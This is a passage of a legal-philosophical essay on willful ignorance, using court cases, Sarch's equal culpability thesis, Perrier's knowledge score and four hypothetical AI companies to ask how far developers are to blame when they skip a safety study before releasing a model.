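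The *Model Penal Code* allows a defence of choosing the lesser evil, but someone who recklessly or negligently helped to create the emergency can't use it against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. A prosecutor would point out that the leading developers started the race they now say they can't leave. That argument would be weaker against a company that entered later because others were already racing.

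Even if all four premises are true, they justify building the system but not releasing it unexamined, unless the delay would let the rival get ahead and do more harm. In the worked example, the study is worth $60 million more than it costs, so skipping it is justified only if the delay would add more than that in expected harm from rivals. A few weeks' delay might do so in a very close race with a less careful rival. But the company's claim to be the better one to build the system depended on its taking more care than the rival, and each test it skips to stay ahead weakens that claim.

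## Willful ignorance: choosing not to find out

The company in the worked example may have skipped the study because of its cost, or because somebody there did not want to know the answer. The second reason could make it a case of willful ignorance, which means suspecting that a damaging fact is true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Courts usually call this willful blindness. It matters most where a law requires knowledge, because many courts treat willfully ignorant defendants as if they had known. For example, the California lead paint ruling may require plaintiffs in a public nuisance suit to prove that an AI developer actually knew of a hazard. Plaintiffs who can't prove that might try to prove willful ignorance instead. A victim who sues for negligence doesn't need to prove either.

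### The Supreme Court's definition

The leading American definition of willful ignorance comes from a patent case about deep fryers, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a unit of Global-Tech, bought a fryer made by its competitor SEB and copied its "cool touch" features. Pentalpha never told its lawyer about the copying, and the lawyer later wrote that Pentalpha's fryer did not violate any of the patents he had found, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2011). SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, and had to prove that Pentalpha knew about the infringement.

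Justice Samuel Alito wrote for eight of the nine justices that a defendant is willfully ignorant of a fact if two conditions hold:

1. He believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. He takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The test is what the defendant himself believed, so it is not enough that a reasonable person would have been suspicious. It is also not enough that he knew of a risk and ignored it, as SCOTUSblog notes in its summary of the case. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk", which Alito thought was too weak. Pentalpha still lost. Alito could think of no reason for it to hide the copying from its lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

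This was the first time the Supreme Court had held that willful ignorance can take the place of knowledge, and the ruling could affect every federal crime that requires knowledge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). State courts have endorsed the idea less often, and North Carolina rejects it. The criminal law scholar Kenneth Simons writes in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that courts have applied it to existing facts, such as whether a package contains drugs, but not to results, such as a death. So a court might treat a developer as having known that its model had a fault, but there is no precedent for treating the developer as having known that the fault would kill someone.

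### Is it enough not to ask?

Federal courts had used the idea long before 2011, but they disagreed about whether a person who simply fails to ask is deliberately avoiding the truth. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), Charles Jewell drove into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat, and said he didn't know the marijuana was there. There was evidence that he knew about the compartment and knew facts suggesting what was in it, but deliberately avoided making sure. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him if he was ignorant "solely and entirely" because of a "conscious purpose" to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court approved this instruction in an opinion by Judge Browning. On that version of events, Jewell could stay ignorant just by leaving the compartment shut.

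Judge Richard Posner took a narrower view in *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990). Nicholas Janis had rented out a house near Chicago, and his tenants used it to take illegal bets by telephone. The house was a short way down a side street off Janis's route to work, and the government argued that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. Posner answered that Janis had shown no curiosity but had done nothing to keep himself from learning the truth. The case would have been different if the house had been on his usual route and he had gone another way to avoid seeing it. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge's instruction on willful ignorance had led the jury to consider avoidance that never happened.

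Posner allowed that a person can avoid the truth by a mental effort as well as a physical act, through "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". But a jury can't easily tell a person who suppresses their curiosity from one who never had any. Posner withdrew the phrase in a 2015 opinion, but still maintained that failing to ask is sometimes so unnatural that it amounts to evasion.

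Juries may convict people who were merely careless if failing to ask is enough, but requiring an active step would let Jewell go free because he only left the compartment shut, although he may have wanted to stay ignorant just as much as a landlord who takes a detour. Simons reads the Supreme Court's phrase "deliberate actions" as apparently requiring active steps, and he is troubled by decisions that require less. Posner's old court, the Seventh Circuit, still does not always require them. In an August 2026 opinion that LAW.co published as *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026), it held that failing to ask "natural and obvious questions" can be enough, particularly for someone with a heightened duty to ask them, such as a business owner who oversees billing.

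Strictly requiring proof of active steps to stay ignorant would work badly for AI companies. Suppose one developer tests every model for a certain danger before release and another has no testing policy. Managers at the first company would have to cancel a test to stay ignorant, which is an active step, but managers at the second could do nothing. The company with the better procedures would be easier to convict. The Seventh Circuit's approach avoids this because it depends on whether the managers had a duty to find out. It is still fair to them as long as the prosecutor must also prove that they kept quiet in order not to know.

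### How it differs from other kinds of ignorance

Suppose a release manager believes a model probably has a dangerous fault, and an engineer has a good test ready to run overnight. The manager is willfully ignorant if he tells the engineer not to run the test because he doesn't want to know the result, and then releases the model.

Now suppose no such test exists and nobody could build one before the release. He still believes the fault is probably there, and he still releases the model for no good reason. He is reckless, but he hasn't avoided learning anything.

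Or suppose the engineer describes the problem and the test in an email that the manager never reads. If he suspected nothing but a reasonable manager would have read it, he is negligent. If he left it unopened because he had guessed what was in it, he is again willfully ignorant.

Finally, suppose he tells her to run the test, but it happens to miss the fault. If the test was good enough to justify changing his mind, he is honestly ignorant and has done nothing wrong.

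Someone can also be sincerely wrong despite the evidence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't exist. This exception would protect a manager who reads an alarming estimate from his staff and is convinced they are mistaken. Not all courts recognise the exception, and Simons finds it hard to justify if "high probability" means more than 50%. A manager who himself thinks a fault is more likely than not can hardly also believe that there isn't one.

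### Why 10% is probably too low

Courts seldom say how high a "high probability" has to be. Simons is nearly certain that the drafters of the *Model Penal Code* meant more than 50%, because they used the weaker phrase "substantial risk" to define recklessness. In the worked example, staff put the chance of a fault at only 10%, so a manager who accepts that figure thinks the model is probably fine. He may be reckless if he avoids the study, but he is not willfully ignorant of the fault, even if he avoids it because he fears what it would show.

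Only strong evidence would change this. If the probability of a fault is 10%, the odds are nine to one against it. A third warning sign would make the odds even only if it were nine times as likely to appear in a model with the fault as in one without it. Another vague complaint would not be that strong, but a test that reproduced part of the dangerous behaviour might be.

A company that stops investigating when it sees a 10% chance that its system is dangerous never gets to 50%, so the Supreme Court's definition of willful ignorance may not apply to it, however determined it was not to find out. A lower threshold would close this loophole, but if it were low enough, any decision to stop testing could look suspicious. It is better to rely on recklessness for these cases, since it covers a much wider range of probabilities.

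The result also depends on which fact the law requires the company to know. If the offence is releasing a model one knows to be faulty, 10% is too low. If the offence is releasing a model one knows carries a serious risk of a fault, a manager who accepts his staff's estimate already knows the relevant fact, and the prosecutor does not need to prove willful ignorance.

### Why the company skipped the study

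If the warning signs had been much stronger and the managers had accepted an estimate of 70%, their reasons for skipping the study would help determine whether they were willfully ignorant. One test is whether they would have accepted the answer if it had been free and immediate. If so, they skipped the study to avoid the expense and delay, but if they would still have refused, they wanted to stay ignorant.

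People often have both motives. A company that wanted to save money as well as stay ignorant would probably not count as willfully ignorant under the *Jewell* instruction, because of the words "solely and entirely". Most courts use looser definitions, but some also require a particular reason for avoiding the truth. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, says the defendant must have avoided learning the facts "in order to have a defense" if later prosecuted. But it doesn't require much evidence of that motive. It held that one defendant's cursory review of a loan agreement was enough to let the jury consider willful ignorance.

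Simons thinks courts should at least require a culpable reason for staying ignorant. In one case he discusses, a woman claimed that she first suspected there were drugs in her car while she was driving on a highway, where it was unsafe to stop and look. If that was true, she had a good reason not to check. Saving time can also be a fairly good reason. Simons cites an example from the philosopher Alexander Sarch about a drug company that declines to study a danger to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of a treatment they need immediately.

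A developer that wants to launch before a competitor has a much worse reason for saving time, but it isn't necessarily trying to stay ignorant. The plaintiffs suing over GPT-4o, for example, accuse OpenAI of rushing its tests, though OpenAI says the tests were thorough. Rushing would be willful ignorance only if someone at OpenAI shortened the testing because they thought longer testing would probably confirm a serious fault.

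The wish to avoid a written finding is the most incriminating of the three motives, but it does not always involve ignorance. A manager who cancels a test so that there will be no report for a court to read is avoiding knowledge, but one who asks an engineer to run the test and tell him the result in person knows the result and is hiding evidence of it.

The cost of investigating a risk often helps show why a company chose not to do it. A company could plausibly have skipped a $20 million study to save money. That explanation is very hard to believe if an existing test would have given the same answer overnight for $20,000.

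### Tests that can't find anything

A company can also avoid the truth by running a test that is unlikely to reveal it. Pentalpha did something like this when it let its lawyer search for patents without telling him whose fryer it had copied. A developer could do the same by hiring outside testers and not telling them about the warning signs it has seen.

Carrie Musselman, the defendant in the Seventh Circuit case *Musselman*, asked questions, but of the wrong people. She was a chiropractor whose medical practice billed Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, for a pain-relief device. Staff stuck the device to a patient's ear, where it stayed for about a week, but the practice billed it under a code for surgical implants. Medicare paid about $6,500 for each device, which had cost the practice $500 or less. Six employees separately raised concerns. Musselman asked the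 manufacturer, who sent her to a consultant who worked for his company, and the consultant told her the code was correct. The jury convicted her of fraud, and the judge sentenced her to 20 months in prison.

The appeals court agreed that the jury could consider willful ignorance, although the trial judge had called this "a close call". The appeals court reasoned that people can't protect themselves by asking questions that obviously won't get a real answer. Musselman could have asked Medicare, or an expert with no financial interest in the device. The court contrasted her with a man in an earlier case who had made several genuine attempts to check the age of someone he was talking to online, and had no other way to find out.

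The same reasoning should apply to a developer that receives complaints about long conversations and tests only short ones. Its managers may have been negligent if they chose short conversations because they cost less to simulate, but they were avoiding the truth if they did so because they expected the long ones to go badly. Every test leaves something out, so a narrow test does not prove a bad motive.

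A court could start by asking how much the test could have changed anyone's mind. Suppose staff put the chance of a fault at 70%. A clean result from the study in the worked example, which finds 80% of faults, would lower that to about 32%. A clean result from a narrower test that finds only 5% of faults would lower it to about 69%. A manager who understood this and still presented the narrower test's clean result as reassuring would need to justify doing so.

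### Measuring what a company could have known

Elija Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure how easily a company could have learned a fact. He starts from a theory in the philosophy of mind that notebooks, phones and other tools can form part of a person's thinking. If a company's databases and AI systems are part of its thinking in the same way, he argues, what it knows should depend on what those systems can establish quickly and reliably. Each method of checking a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

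score = (1 − e) / (1 + T/τ)

T is the time or other resources the method is expected to use, τ is a reference amount that depends on the context, and e is the chance that the method gives the wrong answer. A method that used no resources and was never wrong would score 1. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method. If this score reaches a threshold, the company counts as knowing the fact. Perrier then matches the scores to legal standards.

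| Legal standard | What it means in Perrier's model |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a method whose score passes a high threshold |
| Constructive knowledge (the law treats the company as knowing what it should have found out) | A method that passes a threshold of reasonableness was available, but the company did not run it |
| Willful ignorance | A method with a score close to 1 was available, and the company deliberately chose not to run it |
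| Recklessness | The company relied on a method despite evidence that it scored badly, or without checking it at all |
| Negligence | The company's systems can establish too few of the facts that matter |

The study in the worked example costs $20 million and misses 20% of faults. If the reference cost is also $20 million, the study's score is 0.8 / (1 + 1) = 0.4. An equally reliable test for $20,000 would score 0.8 / 1.001, or about 0.8. Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in his simulations. On these figures, the company would have constructive knowledge of the fault if the cheap test was available, but not if the study was its only option, which seems sensible.

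But the result depends heavily on the reference cost. If that cost is $100 million, the expected harm in the worked example, the study scores about 0.67 and just misses the threshold. If it is $1 billion, the harm if the fault exists, the study scores about 0.78 and passes. Perrier suggests that researchers could derive the thresholds from regulators' guidance and enforcement, but nobody has done this for AI developers. If companies set the figures themselves, they would have a strong incentive to choose ones that made their ignorance look unavoidable.

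Perrier's proposed measure of error, the share of cases in which a method is wrong, can also favour a sham test over a real one. If one model in ten has the fault, a test that always reports "no fault" would be right nine times out of ten and cost nothing, so it would score 0.9, far more than the real study. A court would have to look at how often the method misses a fault that exists.

The model's deepest problem is that it treats being able to find something out as knowing it. Anyone with a phone can look up the population of almost any town in a few seconds, but nobody knows all those figures. A company with good search tools could score close to 1 for thousands of facts that have never occurred to anyone there. The formula has no term for how probable a fact seemed or whether anybody suspected it, so it leaves out the belief that the Supreme Court requires for willful ignorance.

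The model can also make the opposite error and count slow knowledge as ignorance. Perrier simulated two imaginary companies searching a set of 62 documents, one with an old keyword search and the other with an AI system. In one task both found the right answer, but the keyword search took about six seconds and scored 0.63, while the AI system took two seconds and scored 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7, the slower company would not count as knowing the answer, even though it had found it. Perrier calls these simulations toy models, and different settings would remove this result, but any formula that combines speed and accuracy in this way will sometimes produce the same error.

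Perrier's own examples suggest a more modest use for the score. In one, a data scientist notices signs of a serious side effect during a drug trial, and a simple statistical test would confirm it or rule it out. Her manager, afraid of losing regulatory approval, tells her to keep to the agreed plan. The score shows that the test was quick and reliable, so the manager could not credibly say that he refused it to save time. It doesn't show that either of them suspected a side effect, and a court would need other evidence for that, such as her report to him.

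## Does failing to investigate add blame beyond the risk itself?

Suppose a court has evidence that a company's managers suspected a fault in a model, could have checked for it, chose not to, and released the model anyway. They exposed people to a risk and passed up a chance to learn how serious it was. It isn't obvious whether passing up that chance was a separate wrong.

Comparing four imaginary companies helps show whether the missed check itself adds blame. Each releases the model from the worked example, which will cause $1 billion of harm if it has the fault.

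| Company | Situation | Chance of a fault, on its evidence | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Knows the fault is there | 100% | $1 billion |
| B | Has two warning signs, and no useful study exists | 10% | $100 million |
| C | Has the same two signs, and skips the $20 million study | 10% | $100 million |
| D | Has the same two signs, does the study and gets a clean result | 2.2% | $22 million |

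D's figure comes from counting cases. Out of 1,000 models with these warning signs, 100 have the fault and 900 don't. The study catches 80 of the faulty ones and passes the other 20, along with all 900 sound ones. A model with a clean result is therefore faulty with probability

20 / (20 + 900) ≈ 2.2%

Suppose that all four models have the fault. The victims lose the same amount in each case, but A seems the most to blame and D the least. Simons quotes a principle that explains this difference: if two people do the same prohibited thing and differ only in how confident they are of the incriminating fact, the more confident one is more culpable. The principle does not separate B from C, which are equally confident, so if C is more to blame than B, it must be because of the study.

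Husak and Callender's *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* describes two people who each find a gem that looks like a diamond and have the same evidence that it is one. The first has no way to check. The second has a ruby to hand and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but doesn't try because he would rather not know. Husak and Callender point out that refusing the test can't give him the knowledge the test would have given him. He knows no more than the first person does, so any extra blame for not checking needs another source.

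### Sarch's argument

The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch makes the fullest case for extra blame in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He imagines the chief executive of a car maker who suspects that his middle managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, the executive tells them to spend the money on finishing the new headquarters and never to raise the subject again. His suspicion is correct, and an American court could treat him as if he had known about the fraud.

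Courts usually justify this by saying that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, which Sarch calls the equal culpability thesis. He thinks its meaning depends on which people are compared. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud may deserve little blame even if she knows all about it. If willfully ignorant people only had to be as culpable as the least culpable person who knew, a slightly lazy accountant might meet the standard. Sarch therefore compares each willfully ignorant person with someone who knowingly did the same thing in the same circumstances.

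Even so, he doesn't think the thesis is always true. Sarch (2017), in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, describes Patty, who helps her son transport a crate that she suspects contains something illegal. She doesn't look inside because she wants to preserve her relationship with him, and she wouldn't have helped if she had been certain. She seems less culpable than a mother who knew. Sarch defends only a restricted thesis, and his argument for it has roughly six steps:

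1. An act is culpable to the extent that it shows too little regard for the interests of other people that the law protects.
2. Someone who realises that a planned act may endanger those interests has a duty to take reasonable steps to find out more before acting.
3. Breaking this duty without a good enough reason shows too little regard for those interests.
4. Going ahead despite the suspicion is reckless, and this also shows too little regard for them.
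5. When a person does both, and both show disregard for the same interests, the law may judge them together as one larger wrong.
6. That larger wrong sometimes shows at least as much disregard as doing the same thing knowingly.

Sarch concludes that in those cases a court may treat the person as if he had known. In the book review *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, Ferzan (2020) summarises the idea as two culpabilities that together are equivalent to knowledge.

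On this argument, C is more blameworthy than B. C broke its duty to inform itself by skipping a study worth far more than it cost. B broke no such duty because it had no useful way to investigate. Sarch likewise regards a traveller as merely reckless if he is 60% sure that his suitcase contains drugs but has no feasible way to check.

C put the chance of a fault at only 10%, which matters less to Sarch than to most courts. He thinks a suspicion of 30% or 40% is clearly enough for willful ignorance, and that the level required may vary with the harm at stake. Husak and Callender go further. In one of their examples, a stranger pays two tourists to carry a suitcase each and assures them that one is empty, but won't say which. Each tourist then has a 50% chance of carrying drugs, and adding a third tourist with another empty suitcase would reduce it to one in three. Husak and Callender would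 still call them all willfully ignorant, since each has good reason for suspicion. With ten tourists and nine empty suitcases, the chance would be 10%, the same as C's. Husak and Callender accept that there is presumably some lower limit, but don't say where it is.

Sarch also thinks it doesn't matter that C wanted to save money rather than to stay ignorant. He would count as wilfully ignorant anyone who knows that what they are doing will keep them from the truth. Husak and Callender would count only people who want a defence in case they are caught, but Sarch answers that this leaves out too many people. He cites court cases about an employer who avoided finding out the truth to keep a job going and a man who did so to keep his clients. Commercial motives like these are the most likely in an AI company.

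### Do the two wrongs amount to knowledge?

Husak and Callender, who wrote 25 years before Sarch's book, doubted that anyone could establish a general thesis of equal culpability. An earlier defence of the thesis held that no honest person would refuse to find out whether he was about to break the law. They replied that this shows only that the willfully ignorant are dishonest, and dishonest people aren't all equally culpable. They thought it best to suspend judgement without a theory of how to measure culpability, but they expected some willfully ignorant people to be less culpable than those who know, some equally culpable, and some more so. Sarch's first premise is an attempt to provide that theory, and he concedes that the answer varies from case to case by restricting his thesis.

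They also argued that willful ignorance is usually less serious because the typical defendant in these cases is a courier who carries drugs for someone else's profit. They could barely imagine an organiser who didn't know what he was organising. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI developers, because the people who run the project and take most of the profit can be as ignorant about an untested model as anyone else.

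Their other objection is legal. A court can't convict an attempted murderer of murder if his gun jams and nobody dies, even though he may be as wicked as a murderer. In the same way, they argue, a court shouldn't convict someone of a crime that requires knowledge just because he is as bad as someone who knew. Sarch answers that legislatures could write the rule into their statutes. This only partly satisfies Agule, in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, because the law would still treat people as knowing what they don't. If the reckless act is already a crime, Agule would prefer judges to impose a heavier sentence for it and describe honestly what the defendant did. If it isn't a crime, treating the defendant as if he knew turns lawful conduct into a serious offence, and ordinary people who think they understand "knowingly" get no fair warning.

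Child (2021) argues in *Knowledge by any other name* that the two states of mind differ in kind, even if they are equally blameworthy. Someone who hides from a hard decision deceives himself, unlike someone who faces it and chooses to do harm. This seems to describe some managers accurately, and it is a good reason for the law to use separate names, but it doesn't show that C is no worse than B.

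Child's more troublesome objection concerns timing. Sarch needs a failure to inquire followed by a reckless act, but a failure to inquire is an omission, and omissions have no clear beginning or end. Someone who acts recklessly while able to stop and check may be failing to inquire and acting recklessly at the same time. Nearly every reckless person who could have checked would then count as acting knowingly. Child asks whether an arsonist who isn't sure that a building is empty would count as knowing that someone was inside unless he had searched every room. Sarch can say that the duty to inquire is overridden when inquiring is too burdensome. Child replies that this is little help when the act is reckless anyway, because it will hardly ever be reasonable to go ahead without checking.

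The step from two wrongs to one larger wrong can also be disputed. According to Agule, Sarch defends it by saying that the willfully ignorant person missed two opportunities to make sure he did no harm. Agule objects that this reasoning would treat too many people as if they knew. In his example, a man collects a suspicious car more than 100 kilometres from the American border and has no way to find anything hidden in it. During a drive of nearly two hours, he thinks several times that it probably contains drugs, and each time he keeps going. He has missed more opportunities than someone who drove for five minutes, and is perhaps worse, but it would be strange to convict him of knowing about the drugs. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) does argue that people who repeatedly and recklessly let themselves stay ignorant should sometimes count as knowing, but those people, unlike Agule's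 driver, could have found out.

### Counting the same failure twice

Ferzan and Larry Alexander, in their own book, take the simpler view that the typical willfully ignorant person is reckless because the risk he takes is unjustifiable. Sarch agrees that he is at least reckless, but asks what could make him worse than other reckless people. One possible answer, which doesn't involve a second wrong, is that whether a risk is justified depends on the alternatives, and C had a better alternative than B did. If the study C skipped already makes its release harder to justify, treating the omission as a separate wrong counts the same failure twice.

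The table illustrates this objection, assuming that a company cancels the release if it discovers the fault. It shows the net benefit to everybody, in millions of dollars, if the release is worth $500 million or $50 million before subtracting any harm. B has no study to do, so it can only release or not release.

| Value of the release | Release without a study | Do the study first | Don't release |
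|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 420 | 0 |
| 50 | −50 | 6 | 0 |

With the study, the company releases the model 92% of the time, pays $20 million for the study and leaves $20 million of expected harm. When the release is worth $500 million, releasing is B's best option, while C falls $20 million short of its best option. C is worse than B only because C had a better option, so no separate wrong is needed to explain the difference.

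When the release is worth only $50 million, B should not have released either, and falls $50 million short of the best it could have done. C falls $56 million short. C's total should not include a further $50 million for releasing when it should have cancelled, on top of the $56 million for not doing the study, because C could have avoided the harm by either cancelling or studying and didn't need to do both. Adding the two gives $106 million, but C made things at most $56 million worse than they could have been.

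This seems only to restate the bad consequences of C's choice, and Sarch could object that blame depends on attitudes as well as consequences. But it at least shows that a second missed opportunity doesn't automatically double the fault.

### What the price of the study reveals

Agule describes the Principle of Lenity, which Sarch uses to measure attitudes. Under this principle, a wrongful act shows only the least disregard that would explain why a rational and otherwise decent person did it. A vandal who would gladly have committed an act of terrorism is still only as culpable as his vandalism shows, because a little disregard is enough to explain it.

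Sarch doesn't put figures on the principle, but we can try to, using the four companies. Let w be the value a company puts on a dollar of harm to strangers, compared with a dollar of its own. A company that cared about both equally would have w = 1. Suppose the company would earn $50 million from releasing the model, but would have to cancel the release if it discovered the fault.

- A gains $50 million and knowingly causes $1 billion of harm. This makes sense only if w is below 0.05.
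- B gains $50 million and causes $100 million of expected harm, so w is below 0.5.
- C saves $20 million by skipping the study, and also avoids an 8% chance of losing its $50 million profit, which is worth $4 million. It leaves $80 million of expected harm in place to save this $24 million, so w is below 0.3.
- D gains $50 million and leaves $22 million of expected harm. Even a company with w = 1 might do that.

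On the most charitable explanation of their conduct, company A values a dollar of other people's losses at 5 cents, C at 30 cents and B at 50 cents, while D may have valued those losses in full. By this measure, C is worse than B but much better than A.

C looks worse as the study gets cheaper. If the study had been free, C's only reason to refuse it would have been to protect an expected $4 million of profit while exposing others to $80 million of expected harm. Its w would then be below 0.05, as A's is. A rational company refuses free information only if the information wouldn't change what it does, so one that refused a free study would have released the model even if it had known about the fault. With the $20,000 overnight test, the upper limit on w is only slightly above 0.05.

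This supports most of Sarch's view, since he too thinks the case for equal culpability is strongest when checking would have been easy. But it doesn't support his addition. C's release alone shows that w is below 0.5, and its refusal of the study shows that w is below 0.3. Together they still show only that w is below 0.3, so the two failures combined are no worse than the refusal alone. Sarch might answer that someone who reoffends shows more disregard than someone who offends once. That reply is more convincing when something new happens between the two failures, such as a third warning sign, because the company then has another reason to reconsider.

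Others have reached a similar conclusion without adding two wrongs together, as Sarch does. Simons mentions the rationale that willfully ignorant people deserve the same treatment as those who know, because they would most likely have gone ahead even had they known. He also reports the philosopher Gideon Yaffe's view that failing to inquire sometimes shows as much disregard for other people as knowingly doing wrong. In *Ignorance Lost*, Sarch replies that Yaffe probably relies on adding wrongs too, without admitting it.

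Basing blame on what someone would have done has a well-known weakness. Sarch recounts Simons's example of Deborah, who drives carefully on Sundays but is so callous that she would keep driving even if she thought it was far more dangerous. She has a bad character, but she isn't culpable for driving carefully. C's case is different if the study was nearly free, because skipping it revealed C's willingness to cause harm, whereas Deborah has done nothing that reveals hers.

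Real people, however, aren't always rational about unwelcome information. Simons describes an arsonist who switches off a video feed from the house she is about to burn, because it would show her that someone inside will probably die and she doesn't want to know. If she were completely indifferent to the victim, she wouldn't need to switch it off. She avoids looking because she might care enough to stop if she saw a face on the screen. A manager who refuses an overnight test may be like her. He isn't quite as ruthless as the people at A, but he has made sure his conscience can't interfere, so the victims don't benefit from the difference.

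### How people punish willful ignorance

Experiments suggest that many people behave like this manager. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked people to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, taking $6 left a stranger with $1, while taking $5 gave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the fair option. In another version, there was an even chance that the stranger's amounts were swapped, and people could find out by clicking a button for free. More than four in ten didn't click. When taking $6 did hurt the stranger, fewer than four in ten people chose the fair option. Some of those who didn't click would presumably have chosen fairly if they had known, so refusing free information doesn't prove that someone would have done the harm knowingly.

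Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Weber then studied how others judge people who choose to stay ignorant, in *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2014). They again let one person divide money without finding out how the division would affect a receiver. This time a third person saw the decision and the resulting payments, and could punish the divider. The third parties punished people who stayed ignorant and caused an unfair result less than those who caused one knowingly. But they also punished the choice to stay ignorant itself, whatever the result.

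Applied to the four companies, this means that a company that stayed ignorant would be blamed less than A, but would still be blamed. The result counts against the unrestricted equal culpability thesis as an account of what people think, especially since the information was easy to get. It also suggests that people see the refusal to look as wrong in itself, even when no one loses by it. However, the experiment involved small sums in a laboratory, and the punishers may have seen people who declined to look as lazy instead of ruthless. A jury might reason differently about a $1 billion disaster, and people's willingness to punish doesn't settle how much punishment someone deserves.

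### Tracing ignorance back to an earlier choice

Other philosophers ask when the blameworthy act took place. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He thinks this is the right treatment, but he would have known better if he had bothered to read a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read the journal a "benighting act", because it left him ignorant, and the treatment an unwitting wrongful act.

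The doctor is clearly to blame for neglecting his journal, but it is less clear that he is also to blame for the treatment, since he sincerely thought it was best for the baby. Smith found it hard to justify blaming him more than he already deserved for neglecting the journal. A colleague who neglected the same journal but happened to treat no premature babies that month was just as careless.

For C, skipping the study is the benighting act. Unlike the doctor, though, C knows when it releases the model that there is a 10% chance of a fault. It can therefore be to blame for the release directly, so we don't need to trace the blame back to the skipped study. Smith's problem arises in full for a company that stops reading its complaints in January and releases a model in June without suspecting anything. Most of what that company is to blame for is its decision to stop reading them.

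Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman turn this idea into a general argument that people deserve blame much less often than we think. Someone who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for the ignorance. He is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier act or omission for which he is to blame. If that too came from ignorance, the same condition applies again. So he is to blame only if the chain leads back to an act or omission that he knew was wrong at the time. Zimmerman concludes that blameworthy ignorance is rare, while Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident we have found it.

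Levy defends a similar view in *Culpable ignorance*. He holds that people are blameworthy for their ignorance only if they passed up an opportunity to improve their evidence when they themselves judged that they ought to take it. Otherwise, he thinks, nobody could reasonably expect them to take it. Philip Robichaud replies that we can reasonably expect people to improve their evidence in more circumstances than this, and that culpable ignorance is more common than Levy believes.

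The disagreement affects C because its managers know about the risk but may not think they are doing anything wrong. They may believe that a 10% chance is normal in their industry, or that responsible companies don't delay a launch for it. If they sincerely believe this, and didn't come to believe it through earlier conduct they knew was wrong, Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse them. If one of them thought "we really ought to do this study" and approved the release anyway, he is to blame on all of these views.

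The drawback of Rosen's view is that it most easily excuses the most callous managers. It blames a manager who worries about strangers but gives in to pressure, and excuses one who never considers that strangers matter. Philosophers who base blame on how much a person cares about others avoid this result, because the callous manager's conduct shows less concern for the victims than his colleague's does. Rosen can answer that the callous manager had no reason, as he saw things, to act differently, and that it is unfair to punish him for failing to see one. This answer is a serious one when someone has grown up with terrible values, but it is much less persuasive for executives whose own safety policy requires a study after a warning sign.

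### Three variations on company C

The theories agree that C is usually worse than B, so they are easier to tell apart when the facts change.

Suppose that C's model has the fault, but is one of the 20% of cases that the study would have missed. If C had done the study, it would have got a clean result, released the model just as D did, and caused the same harm. On Sarch's theory, this doesn't reduce C's blame, because C didn't know that the study would fail, and its decision showed the same disregard. The view that C's risk was less justified leads to the same answer, since it also depends on what C knew at the time. But on Smith's account, and on Rosen and Zimmerman's, the earlier choice must explain the later ignorance, and here C would have been ignorant anyway. These accounts still allow us to blame C for skipping the study, but not easily for being unaware of the fault. Zimmerman has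 argued elsewhere that luck affects how many things a person is to blame for, but not how much he is to blame, and this seems right about C.

Now suppose there was no fault, as will happen nine times out of ten. Nobody can know about a fault that doesn't exist, so the equal culpability thesis has no knowing counterpart to compare C with. Sarch leaves open whether a person can be willfully ignorant of something false. But when C made its decision, it could have removed the same $80 million of expected harm, and the decision showed the same indifference. C is therefore as culpable as before under both the theories that compare risks and those based on disregard, although most people will be less angry with it. On Smith's account, the benighting act was the same but nothing bad followed from it.

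The theories differ most when there was a good reason to skip the study. Imagine that hospitals need the model immediately to deal with a computer virus, and that delaying its release for the study would cause $100 million of harm to patients, so the study would do more harm than good. If C skips the study for that reason, C has broken no duty on Sarch's theory, C's risk is as justified as B's, and nobody has reason to call C indifferent.

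But C's managers might skip the study because they fear what it would find, without considering the hospitals at all. According to Sarch, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman would ask only whether there were good reasons to stay ignorant, not whether anyone acted on them. Sarch thinks this question is necessary for judging willful ignorance but not sufficient, though he also holds that motives generally shouldn't affect guilt. Webster (2021), in *How to theorise about the criminal law*, questions why culpability should leave out motives when judges consider them in sentencing. On the view that indifference itself is blameworthy, these managers are worse than the ones who considered the hospitals. It seems best to say that both groups made a permissible decision, but that the frightened managers deserve a lower opinion because they were willing to expose people to an unjustified risk, even though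 they happened not to.

Companies more often have a nearly good reason not to investigate. If the delay would cost patients $75 million, the total cost of the study would be $95 million, which is more than it would save. If the delay would cost them $50 million, the total would be $70 million, and C ought to do the study, but only just. A company that misjudges such a close case is very different from A, and a rule that treated every unjustified refusal to investigate as knowledge would ignore that difference.

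### Offences of failing to find out

Husak and Callender propose a separate offence for people who suspect that they are committing a crime and don't take reasonable steps to check. It would punish the failure to inquire, so a courier who refused to look in a suspicious suitcase would be guilty even if it was empty. They presume it would be less serious than knowingly carrying drugs. Child also prefers creating new offences to pretending that such people knew, and points to the growing number of British offences that punish companies for failing to prevent a crime.

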